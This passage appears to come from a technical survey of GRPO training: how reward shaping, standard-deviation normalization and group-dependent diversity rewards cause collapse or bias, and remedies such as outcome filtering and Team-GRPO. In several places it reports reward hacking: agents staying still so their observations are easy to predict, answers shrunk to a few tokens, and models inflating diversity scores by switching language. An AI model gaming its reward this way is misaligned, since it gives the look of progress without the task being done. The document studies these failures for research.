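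The coefficient also matters in mixed groups, where the gap between passing and failing mostly determines σ. In the group with two correct answers, a length difference worth 0.25 in reward at λ = 0.3 changes the advantage by about 0.5, while the same difference at λ = 0.03 changes it by about 0.05.

The derivation also applies when every answer in a group succeeds. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for groups in which every answer earns the full answer reward, and likewise finds that the coefficient generally remains in mixed groups.

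Enlarging small reward differences doesn't always ruin a run. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains recommenders with a reward averaged over many people's choices. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a list that matches one person out of 40 can get the same advantage as a list in another group that matches all 40. One run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model diverged, but a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with a control on length trained normally, and the division improved its results.

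### Agents that became predictable

Wang tested the cancellation on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, a Qwen3 model also predicts features of its next observation, such as its location. A program scores the prediction from 0 to 1, and λ times the change in this score Φ since the previous step is added to the reward, with λ = 0.1. Over an episode, these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the prediction reward can alter the total by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

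The main runs used four attempts per task and lasted 150 training steps. The table shows success rates on 140 test games.

| Model size | GRPO, no prediction reward | GRPO, with prediction reward | Prediction reward, no division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 17.9% | 0.0% | – |
| 4B | 42.9% | 0.7% | 52.9% |
| 8B | 45.0% | 0.0% | – |

The 4-billion-parameter model improved at first, reaching 34% in validation at step 25, but by step 85 it solved nothing. Its prediction accuracy had risen to 1 and its episodes ran to the 50-step limit. In replays, the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action at a rate of 0.93 instead of 0.21. This made the next observation easy to predict, because little changed. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that minimizes surprise wouldn't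 stay in a dark room.

The coefficient sweep matched the algebra, and making λ ten times smaller did not make training safer. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages in all-fail groups reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and average success over the last six validation checks was 1%, 0% and 1%.

Once success begins to fall, more groups consist entirely of failures, so the prediction reward controls more of the update and success falls further. In Wang's runs with eight and sixteen attempts per task, the share of all-fail groups climbed to 100%. Larger groups did not prevent the collapse when the total number of attempts stayed fixed. Success reached zero at step 135 with groups of eight and at step 80 with groups of sixteen.

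Removing only the division prevented it. The resulting model scored 52.9%, above the GRPO baseline, but a model trained without either the division or the prediction reward scored 57.9%. These two scores are within each other's margin of error, so the prediction reward had no clear effect, good or bad, once the division was removed.

Results with other ways of computing the advantage support the same diagnosis. PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++, which divides by a batch-wide standard deviation, all avoided collapse with the prediction reward. GiGPO, which adds a comparison between individual steps but still divides by the group's standard deviation, collapsed. Each result comes from one run.

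Timing also matters. Wang removed the division from a collapsed model's training 70 steps after its success rate first reached zero, but the model did not recover in 50 more steps. By then every attempt failed and nearly every prediction was correct, so the rewards gave it almost nothing to learn from. Slowly reducing λ to zero also failed, because performance began to decline while λ was still about 0.068. A faster schedule that reached zero while the model was still improving early in training prevented the collapse, and the final validation average was 40.1%.

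Another control replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance. Validation success averaged 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for the baseline. Enlarged noise evidently slows learning, but a complete collapse to zero also seems to require a signal that the agent can learn to control.

The same thing happened in WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a catalogue of 1,000 products, the prediction reward reduced success from 60.0% to 0.5%, and removing the division restored it to 57.5%. With 1.18 million products, the prediction reward reduced success from 28.5% to 0.5%. The explanation is less certain here, because WebShop gives graded scores and groups with identical task rewards do not form. Wang argues that differences in prediction still dominated the spread within groups, but how much each reward contributed was not recorded.

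### Pooling steps instead of attempts

Advantages of 7 to 9 are impossible in a group of four. The largest possible advantage among n rewards is √(n − 1), which is 1.73 for four rewards. (Wang's formula uses a standard deviation with divisor n − 1, which gives 1.5.)

But Wang's software treats every step as a separate sample and pools the steps of all four attempts before computing the mean and standard deviation. The pool can contain 200 rewards, which raises the limit to about 14, because one unusual reward among 200 can be many more standard deviations from the mean than one among four.

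The guarantee about episode totals also doesn't help when steps are pooled, because the software normalizes the individual rewards and never uses the total. If the prediction scores alternate between 0 and 1, the rewards alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, even though the total stays within 0.1 of zero.

*SocialRL* (2026) pools rewards over attempts and turns in the same way and proves that in large groups the division only rescales a task's ordinary policy gradient. The rescaling is largest for tasks whose rewards hardly differ, so the theorem doesn't rule out a tiny shaping term dominating the batch.

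### Filtering on the wrong score

Collapse can occur without pooling steps. Yu used groups of five whole answers, where no advantage can exceed 2, and asked whether discarding unanimous groups would help. That depends on how the trainer recognizes them. The training library verl lets users choose which quantity its dynamic sampling compares. If they choose the shaped score, a group where every answer fails stays in the batch whenever its answers get different length penalties.

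Yu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for 40 steps with λ = 0.3, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH problems. In these runs, filtering a group meant setting its advantages to zero. The table shows final accuracy as a fraction.

| Filter | GSM8K, 1.5B, GRPO | GSM8K, 1.5B, no division | MATH, 7B, GRPO | MATH, 7B, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.675 |
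| Shaped score | 0.040 | 0.747 | 0.000 | 0.639 |
| Outcome | 0.754 | 0.738 | 0.647 | 0.665 |

The small model started at about 0.715 on GSM8K and the larger one at just over 0.5 on MATH. The first column averages four runs, and every other figure comes from a single run. Yu calls the runs without the division Dr. GRPO, although removing that division was the only change from the GRPO runs.

On GSM8K, the collapsed models gave answers of about 3 to 18 tokens. While training was healthy, the shaped-score filter removed only about 2 of the 32 groups in a batch, compared with 16 to 24 for the outcome filter. In a MATH run at each model size, the shaped-score filter removed all 32 once the model had collapsed and its failed outputs were identical. Reducing λ to 0.1 didn't prevent collapse in the runs without an outcome filter, which ended at 0.055 and 0.033.

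Yu repeated the comparison in verl's official DAPO trainer, which replaces the groups it discards. Filtering on the shaped score gave 0.160 accuracy, and the trainer never ran a second round of generation in 40 steps. Filtering on the outcome gave 0.763, with extra generation in 29 steps. The published DAPO recipe avoids the problem because it filters on accuracy, but a user who changes the setting gets no error message.

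Some shaping terms did no visible damage. The three runs in which Yu favoured the longest wrong answers ended between 0.736 and 0.754, and the three in which Yu favoured wrong answers in the expected format ended between 0.736 and 0.769. This may be because padding or formatting an answer leaves the reasoning in place, whereas cutting it to a few tokens does not. But each condition had one run of 40 steps, so slower damage remains possible.

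All of Yu's runs trained low-rank adapters, a small set of added parameters, on models from one family. Wang's agents also came from a single model family and were trained with about a quarter of the usual budget, mostly in single runs. The collapses are too large and consistent to be seed noise, but neither study shows how often they would occur in large-scale training.

### Groups in which every answer passes

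Yu attributes the collapse to all-fail groups, but the length penalty applies to correct answers too. When all five answers pass, the shortest again gets an advantage of about 1.41 for any positive λ, if the lengths are spread as before. Rewarding ever shorter correct answers could eventually remove the reasoning that makes them correct. All-pass groups were probably more common than all-fail groups at first, since accuracy started at 71.5%. The outcome filter removes both kinds of group, so its success doesn't show which kind started the collapse.

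One of Yu's checks, on a 7-billion-parameter model, could have helped separate the two explanations. The model solved 91% of GSM8K before training and had at most one all-fail group in a batch of 32. Yu inferred that there would be little pressure to collapse and did not run the full comparison. If the model had collapsed, that would have suggested the all-pass groups were the cause.

Lee, Lee and colleagues argue in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) that length terms on wrong answers are the main cause. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with groups of sixteen. Correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and a second coefficient, β, scaled a length term on wrong answers. The table gives results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

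| Run | Final accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| β = 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Training collapsed with β = 0.01, which is consistent with the cancellation, but one of the two runs with β = 0 also failed, even though its wrong answers had no length term. The printed formula for these runs also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. If the code matched the formula, all-fail groups pushed toward longer answers, and the shortening must have come from something else, most likely the bonus for correct answers.

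Another comparison by Lee and colleagues supports the same conclusion. GRPO-LEAD, as they print its reward, gives every wrong answer −1 and favours shorter correct ones, yet it fell to 55.8%. They have more direct evidence for their explanation from a run that subtracted 0.3 times the relative length from every answer's reward. That run fell to 68.0%, with answers averaging 561 tokens, but the penalty also affected correct answers.

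All-fail groups were also rare in this setting. Lee and colleagues calculate that sixteen attempts at a problem with a 20% success rate all fail 2.8% of the time. At a 90% success rate, all sixteen pass 19% of the time. They suggest that all-fail groups cause explosive updates as σ approaches zero, but no advantage in a group of sixteen can exceed 3.87.

### Length rewards for correct answers only

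The five-answer example shows what different remedies do to the shortest answer in a unanimous group.

| Method | All fail, λ = 0.3 | All pass, λ = 0.3 | All pass, λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.41 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| No division | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.0125 |
| Outcome filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length term for correct answers only | 0 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| The same, with all-pass groups removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

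Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, belongs in the fourth row. It gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers and measures their length against a budget, normally 85% of their recent average. It raises the bonus coefficient by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5% when accuracy drops by more than two points.

ACOER ended at 88.4% on MATH-500 and 2,134 tokens per answer, a 62% reduction in length with almost no loss of accuracy. On the hardest problems, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The adjustable coefficient cancels when all sixteen answers pass, so lowering it reduces the pressure toward brevity only in mixed groups, which makes it a weaker safeguard than it appears. ACOER's run stayed stable, but so did one of the two runs with a fixed bonus.

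Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a length factor instead of adding a length term. Their method, GR3, gives an answer with task reward R and length ℓ the reward

R / (1 + αℓ/ℓ̄),

where ℓ̄ is the group's average length. A wrong answer with R = 0 still gets zero at any length, so all-fail groups produce no signal. With pass/fail rewards, this is equivalent to applying a length penalty only to correct answers.

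Li and colleagues show that when every answer in a group has the top reward, answers longer than average get negative advantages however small α is. GR3 therefore removes those groups, which puts it in the last row of the table. For the remaining groups, Li and colleagues choose the largest α that almost always gives a top-scoring answer of average length a nonnegative advantage.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with both methods. Accuracy is averaged over repeated attempts.

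| Method | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4% | 13,213 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1% | 11,079 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| GR3 | 60.1% | 7,923 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

In a separate comparison, adding a length term to the reward degraded task performance at every coefficient tested. An earlier method that penalizes length only in correct answers also did worse, reaching 76.0% on MATH-500 with a coefficient of only 0.01, compared with 87.2% for GRPO. Li and colleagues attribute this to its use of the group's standard deviation of lengths, which turns a difference of a few tokens into a large penalty when a model answers an easy prompt consistently. GRPO's own division by the standard deviation of rewards would have the same effect in groups where every answer is correct.

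GR3 also works with graded rewards, which don't clearly separate correct answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues argue that multiplication makes the length signal weak when the reward R is low. That is true before normalization, but normalization undoes it when every answer in a group has the same low reward. If all of them score 0.05, only the length factor varies, and the division in normalization restores the length signal to full size. Groups where every answer fails are fully protected from this only if failed answers score exactly zero.

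### Removing, replacing or avoiding the signal

Removing the standard-deviation division is the simplest remedy, and it worked in both Wang's and Yu's experiments. It keeps the shaping term in proportion to its coefficient whether a group passes or fails. Ge and colleagues' curvature argument for the division does not apply when every answer fails, because σ then measures the spread of the shaping term, not the task's difficulty. But without the division, a useful shaping term may be too weak, as the format reward was in *GDPO*, so its coefficient has to be chosen carefully.

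Normalizing the task and shaping rewards separately, as GDPO does, still enlarges tiny gaps in the shaping reward. Wang tested this approach with the shaping contribution capped at λ. It avoided collapse, but two runs scored 27.9% and 32.1%, while their baselines scored 42.9% and 40.7%.

Wang also kept the division and dropped only the all-fail groups, which discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. Wang calls this a partial rescue because validation success averaged ten points below the baseline. On the larger 140-game test, the gap was about two points (40.7% against 42.9%), so filtering may have worked nearly as well as training without the shaping term. Filtering also removes the shaping term from the groups that the term was meant to help.

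An outcome filter needs usable pass/fail judgments, but apparently they don't have to be perfect. When Yu randomly reversed 15% of the judgments, accuracy after correcting for the errors was 0.756, about the same as with a reliable checker. This result comes from a single run, and random errors are easier to tolerate than errors a model can learn to exploit.

*Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives all-fail groups a learning signal through a separate advantage based on the new states that each attempt reaches. The coefficient on this advantage is multiplied by the share of all-fail groups in the batch, so the extra signal fades as the agent improves. An attempt's advantage therefore depends on how attempts at other tasks turned out, so the same failed group can get a larger or smaller update in a different batch.

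A trainer can also move the signal out of the reward. Wang trained the 4-billion-parameter agent to write the correct prediction through a supervised loss, which doesn't pass through the advantage. Three runs reached 68.6%, 57.9% and 52.1%, all above their baselines. However, one run trained on predictions made of random words reached 87.1%, so the gain probably didn't come from learning to predict. At 8 billion parameters, two of three runs trained this way on correct predictions collapsed to zero.

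The remaining option is to leave out the shaping term and sample more attempts. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) uses 32 attempts for each of 90 tasks and rewards only success. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, every attempt fails in 81% of groups of four, compared with 19% of groups of 32. A lone success among 32 attempts gets an advantage of 5.57, which is 31 times the size of each failure's. Because only success is rewarded, this large advantage goes to an attempt that completed the task.

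## Rewards computed from the whole group (September 2025 to November 2026)

Removing the standard-deviation division stopped the collapses that small shaping terms had caused. But even without that division, when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, GRPO changes what training maximizes by subtracting the group mean, a step that was harmless in the earlier cases.

Designers use such rewards mainly because reinforcement learning tends to make models repetitive. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.28 different answers before GRPO training and 2.08 after.

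### Rewarding answers for being different

That measurement comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, which introduced a method called DARLING in September 2025. A trained classifier identifies which answers in a group mean the same thing. An answer's distinctness is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it, and its reward is its quality score multiplied by its distinctness. If two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun, those two each have a distinctness of 2/3 and the other two each have 1. DARLING subtracts the group mean from these rewards but does not divide by the standard deviation.

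With groups of eight, the DARLING model gave 5.49 different answers, compared with 2.28 for a model trained in the same way without the distinctness factor, and its quality also rose. On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING solved 3.5 percentage points more problems than one trained with GRPO when given one attempt per problem, and 7.6 points more when given 128.

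Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, used a simpler reward to make a model choose evenly from a list of L items. If f is the share of the group's valid answers that name the same item, a valid answer earns

1 − (f − 1/L),

and an invalid one earns −1. They call the method GAPO. When they asked the trained 32-billion-parameter model 500 times to name a city, a food or something else from an open category, it gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24 before training.

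Anschel and colleagues argue that the usual estimator remains unbiased with such rewards. Their central condition is that the reward may depend on the sampled answers but must not contain the model's parameters explicitly. GAPO's reward meets this condition, but the condition justifies a different update from the one GRPO makes. If R = r₁ + … + r_G is the group's total reward, then

∇E[R] = E[R · (s₁ + … + s_G)].

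The correct update multiplies each answer's gradient, sᵢ, by the total reward of the group. GRPO instead multiplies sᵢ by answer i's own reward minus the group mean. With ordinary rewards this simplification is harmless, because another answer's reward rⱼ does not depend on answer i, so E[rⱼ · sᵢ] = 0 for j ≠ i. With GAPO's reward, each additional answer that names Paris lowers the reward of every other answer that names Paris, so these terms are no longer zero.

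The proof that the leave-one-out baseline does not change the expected gradient fails for the same reason. The siblings' rewards, and therefore their mean bᵢ, now depend on answer i, so E[bᵢ · sᵢ] is generally no longer zero.

### The alpha identity

In November 2026, Gao, Shi and colleagues worked out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* what the expected update becomes. They assume that the model draws the G answers independently and that the order of an answer's siblings doesn't affect its reward. The quantity to maximize is J, the expected mean reward of a group. The derivation needs two functions of a single answer y:

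- own(y) is the average reward that y receives, taken over the siblings it might have.
- ext(y) is the average total reward of the other G − 1 answers when y is in their group.

ext(y) is the same for every y under an ordinary reward, but under a diversity reward it is higher for unusual answers, because they make the other answers in the group more distinct.

Since J is E[R]/G and all answers play the same role, the formula for ∇E[R] gives

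∇J = E[(own(y) + ext(y)) · s].

REINFORCE with a baseline that ignores the group multiplies s only by the answer's own reward, which leaves E[own(y) · s]. The leave-one-out baseline subtracts the siblings' mean reward, which depends on y through ext(y)/(G − 1). All three updates therefore have the form

E[(own(y) + α · ext(y)) · s],

and differ only in α.

| Update | α | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
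| True gradient of J | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| REINFORCE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RLOO, and GRPO without the division | −1/(G − 1) | −1 | −0.33 | −0.14 |

GRPO's update also carries the usual factor of (G − 1)/G, which only changes the step size. The sign of α matters much more, because an answer that raises its siblings' rewards should get extra credit, but GRPO reduces its credit. Larger groups bring α closer to 0, so GRPO's update approaches REINFORCE's rather than the true gradient.

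Gao and colleagues interpret α using game theory, with each answer as a player that receives a payoff. At α = 1, every player receives the group's total reward, so they form a team. At α = 0, each receives only its own reward, and training can settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Under GRPO, a player's payoff is its own reward minus the mean of the others' rewards. These payoffs always sum to zero, which makes the game a tournament, and a player can raise its payoff by lowering the others' rewards. Biologists have described the same effect in small populations, where natural selection can favour spite.

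### How much of a diversity bonus survives

Suppose a group has two answers and each earns a reward of q(1 + 2D), where q is the answer's quality and D is its distance from the other answer, from 0 for a copy to 1 for something completely different. Two completely different answers of quality 0.8 earn 2.4 each, while two identical answers of the same quality earn 0.8 each. Subtracting the group mean makes every advantage zero in both cases, so the model learns nothing from the first pair's higher reward.

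If the qualities differ, the first answer's advantage is

½ (q₁ − q₂)(1 + 2D).

The better answer always scores higher, and its margin grows with the distance between the two answers. Raising the diversity coefficient to get more variety therefore pushes the model harder toward the better answer, especially when the two answers are very different.

In larger groups, part of the bonus gets through. Suppose the trainer adds λ times an answer's mean distance from its siblings, and let Φ(y) be the average distance between y and another answer from the model. The bonus contributes λΦ(y) to own(y). It also contributes λΦ(y) to ext(y), because each of the G − 1 siblings gets a 1/(G − 1) share of its bonus from its distance to y. The true gradient counts both contributions, for a weight of 2. GRPO counts the first and subtracts a fraction of the second, for a weight of 1 − 1/(G − 1). The share that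 survives is

(G − 2) / (2(G − 1)),

which is 0 for two answers, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight. It stays below one half for any group size. This is consistent with the good results of DARLING and GAPO, since a bonus at 3/7 of its intended strength can still increase diversity.

For a bonus of this kind, a trainer can fix the problem by multiplying λ by 2(G − 1)/(G − 2), which is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. No multiplier works for groups of two, because none of the bonus's effect remains.

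Retuning the coefficient is also inexact when the reward is a product of graded quality and distance, as in DARLING. The true gradient weights the distance between two answers in proportion to the sum of their qualities, while GRPO uses one quality minus a fraction of the other, and changing the coefficient can't turn that difference into the sum. The remaining loss may be small, however. In exact calculations with a handful of possible answers, Gao and colleagues found that GRPO with the best coefficient reached 11% of the optimal objective for groups of two, 89% for four and 96% for eight, compared with 70% for groups of eight with the default coefficient.

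The loss depends on how the reward divides credit. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) had already proved that if every answer in the group receives the same group score, all the advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing. But if the trainer splits one unit of reward among the correct answers, GRPO reaches the same optimum as the true gradient for every group size that Gao and colleagues calculated.

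### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues propose an advantage that sets α to +1. Let R(S) be the total reward of a set of answers S, calculated as if S were the whole group. Team-GRPO gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = R(all answers) − (G/(G − 1)) · R(all answers except i).

This is G times the change in the group's mean reward from adding answer i. The second term doesn't depend on answer i, so it is a valid baseline and drops out of the expected update. The first term contains both the answer's own reward and the other answers' rewards, as the true gradient requires.

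A group of four responses might contain three copies of an answer of quality 1 and one different answer of quality 0.2. Each response's reward is its quality plus its mean distance from the other three.

| Answer | Quality | Reward | Mean-centred advantage | Team-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three copies | 1.0 | 1.33 | +0.03 | −0.40 |
| The different answer | 0.2 | 1.20 | −0.10 | +1.20 |

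The group's mean reward is 1.3 with the different answer and would be 1.0 without it. GRPO nevertheless makes that answer less likely, while Team-GRPO strongly reinforces it. If the designer thinks such a poor answer should not gain from being different, the diversity coefficient is too high. GRPO would hide that mistake by weakening the bonus.

For rewards based on pairwise distances, Team-GRPO needs almost no extra computation. The trainer already has a table of distances, and deleting answer i's row and column gives the rewards without that answer. If a judge has to score the group as a whole, each group needs G additional judgments. Team-GRPO's updates are also noisier than RLOO's. In the exact calculations, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times as high for groups of four or more, and 5.3 times as high for groups of three. Using more prompts per step reduces this noise but not GRPO's bias.

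When a group has only two answers, removing one leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the trainer instead estimates the pair's expected total reward from the remaining answer and the rest of the batch. In the earlier example of two answers of quality 0.8, suppose that estimate is 3.2, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.5. Each answer then gets +1.6 if the two are different and −1.6 if they are copies.

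To test the theory on a language model, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four lettered options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. They could read the model's probability for each letter directly. GRPO with two answers per prompt put all the probability on the best option, whether the bonus coefficient was 0, 1 or 5. Team-GRPO with a coefficient of 1 settled at probabilities of 54%, 29%, 14% and 4%. GRPO with four answers per prompt reached almost the same probabilities with the coefficient tripled, as the retuning formula predicts.

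### Reproducing survey answers

Some rewards aim at a particular distribution instead of the greatest possible variety. Gao and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each option. The model answers as a randomly selected adult from a given country. If t(y) is the share of that country's respondents who chose option y, the reward is

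2t(y) − (share of siblings that also chose y).

Let π(y) be the model's probability of choosing y. Then own(y) is 2t(y) − π(y), and ext(y) is −π(y) plus a constant. The true gradient therefore depends on 2t(y) − 2π(y), and training stops when π equals t. Under GRPO, the weight on π(y) is only (G − 2)/(G − 1), so the update reaches zero only when the differences between options are larger in π than in t. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, the formulas give the following end points.

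| Method | Probability of the majority option |
|---|---|
| GRPO, G = 2 | 100% |
| GRPO, G = 4 | 80% |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 73% |
| REINFORCE | 70% |
| Team-GRPO | 60% |

The training runs followed this pattern closely. Each run lasted 200 steps with 256 answers per step, so runs with smaller groups covered more questions. The next table gives the squared distance between the model's answers and the survey's on 510 unseen questions. Lower is better, and the untrained model scored 0.197.

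| Method | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the division | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| GRPO with the division | 0.508 | 0.207 | – |
| REINFORCE | 0.131 | – | – |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two answers per question, GRPO training made the model much worse. On 97% of the test items, at least nine in ten of its answers were the same. Team-GRPO's error was about 0.40 lower (95% interval 0.38 to 0.43, reflecting the choice of questions). Results from different training seeds differed by at most 0.042, too little to explain that gap. With eight answers, GRPO did slightly better than the untrained model, but its error was still more than twice Team-GRPO's.

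REINFORCE with two answers per question beat GRPO with eight. The standard baseline reduced noise, but here it did more harm than that noise would have.

### Open-ended requests

For NoveltyBench, Gao and colleagues trained the same model with the reward q(1 + 2D). Here q is a reward model's score, and D is the mean distance between the answers' text embeddings, which represent their meaning as numbers. The benchmark's utility score sums the quality of the different answers among ten, with less weight on later ones. The table shows averages over three seeds and 400 prompts.

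| Model | Utility | Different answers | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, G = 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO led GRPO in utility by 1.16 for groups of two (95% interval 0.52 to 1.80) and by 0.56 for groups of eight (0.32 to 0.81). The GRPO models had moved further from the original model, which could have lowered their utility, but when the researchers compared checkpoints at equal distances, Team-GRPO still led by 0.84 for groups of two and 0.62 for groups of eight. A separate language model that judged 100 of the prompts also preferred Team-GRPO at both group sizes.

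The GRPO model's first answers were better, so a user who reads only one answer might prefer it. It chose 23 in seven of ten attempts when asked to pick a random prime below 50. With groups of two, raising the diversity coefficient from 1 to 2 reduced the number of different answers from 3.19 to 2.65, as the two-answer formula suggests. With a coefficient of only 0.25, GRPO and Team-GRPO ended with nearly the same utility (3.80 and 3.84), because the reward then gives diversity little weight.

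The team that designed Team-GRPO ran these experiments on one 9-billion-parameter model, trained with low-rank adapters. The identity doesn't depend on the model, and the researchers confirmed it by enumerating every possible group in small examples. How much the correction helps in larger models or longer runs is much less certain.

### The division is a separate problem

All the GRPO results in the NoveltyBench table use mean-centred advantages without dividing by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO recommends. DARLING also omits this division. With this kind of reward, omitting it stops scoring noise from being magnified but does not correct the wrong sign of α.

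Keeping the division doesn't help with two answers either. It reduces each difference to its sign, and a bonus that both answers share has already cancelled out. In larger groups, the division changes where training settles, sometimes for the better. In the test with four lettered options, GRPO with groups of four should put 87.5% of the probability on the best option without the division and 68.6% with it, while the true optimum is 53.7%. On the survey questions, the division made the error slightly worse. The benefit in the first case seems to come from two errors that happen to partly offset each other.

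The division had a clear cost in DARLING's own experiments. With it, the trained model gave 3.35 different answers on NoveltyBench instead of 5.49.

### Choosing the right alpha

Gao and colleagues treat α = 1 as the intended value for most published methods, because researchers judge these methods by properties of a whole set of answers, such as coverage or distance from a target distribution. But the right value also depends on how the designer wrote the reward.

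Arabi and colleagues trained models to sample from a stated distribution, such as a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct initially gave heads a probability of 67.8%, and training reduced this to 4.1%. Their reward for an outcome y is

2 · (t(y) − share of siblings with the same outcome),

where t(y) is now the stated probability. It penalizes agreement with siblings twice as heavily as the survey reward does, so the gradient of an answer's own reward already leads to the target and α should be 0. They proved in September 2026 that subtracting the group mean adds a push toward fewer outcomes, with a weight of 1/G. They accepted this bias because it is tiny in their groups of 64. Using Team-GRPO with this reward would overcorrect, and a model with a 60/40 target would settle at 55/45.

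Win rates within a group, as in *Pref-GRPO*, are a more extreme case. Their total is fixed, so every Team-GRPO advantage would be zero.

Li, Jia and Chen (2026), in *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings*, reached a similar diagnosis for models that generate video. Suppose a first frame shows a falling cloth that goes on to touch an object in 60% of real continuations. A reward for matching the one recorded continuation is highest, on average, if the model always shows contact. Their reward therefore gives more credit for matching the recorded outcome when that outcome is rare, and subtracts a term for agreeing with the other videos in the group. They note that the current video then affects the group mean through the other videos' rewards, which pulls the model back toward the likelier outcome.

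To avoid this, they recalculate each sibling's reward as if the current video were absent and use the average of these rewards as the baseline. This produces an unbiased update with α = 0, and Gao and colleagues describe the same baseline for designers who want that value. On three of four video models, the method brought the distribution of landing times 9 to 10% closer to the simulated one than the best competing method.

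### Other ways to credit a set

Several methods had avoided the wrong sign before November 2026 by giving each answer credit for its contribution to a set. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of n answers by multiplying its mean reward by its number of different reasoning strategies, then dividing by n. It samples more than n answers, forms sets of n from them and compares each set's score with the average. An answer's advantage is the average result of this comparison over the sets that contain it. This estimate is unbiased, but it can't work when the set is as large as the group.

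On the survey questions, Gao and colleagues found that Poly-EPO's estimator had errors of 0.078 with four answers and 0.074 with eight, about the same as Team-GRPO's. The gain thus comes from following the right gradient. Team-GRPO's advantage over Poly-EPO is that it also works with two answers.

Orney and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics using GRPO with a diversity bonus. With 32 or more attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model, while Poly-EPO continued to improve. They attribute this to adding the bonus to the reward. If the model solves a problem with probability p, an unusual wrong answer gets a positive advantage only when its bonus exceeds the average by more than p/λ, which becomes harder as the model improves. GRPO's treatment of the siblings' rewards could also have weakened the bonus. Poly-EPO changed both the objective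 and the estimator, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, measure how much the group's diversity score falls when they remove an answer, and add this amount to the answer's GRPO advantage. Because they add it after the normalization, the group mean can't cancel it. The diversity term matches Team-GRPO's up to a constant, but the task reward is still divided by the standard deviation. The method needs at least three answers per group. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8% when added to GRPO, and from 51.7% to 53.8% when added to DAPO. Neither baseline had a diversity reward, so these gains don't show how much the better estimator contributes. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly credits an answer with the coverage that the group would lose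 without it.

An unbiased estimator still depends on a good measure of diversity. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), which also rewards contributions to coverage, acknowledges that similar embeddings do not always indicate similar reasoning. When DARLING's developers replaced their classifier with a count of word sequences that no other answer contained, the model often raised its diversity score on mathematics problems by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.
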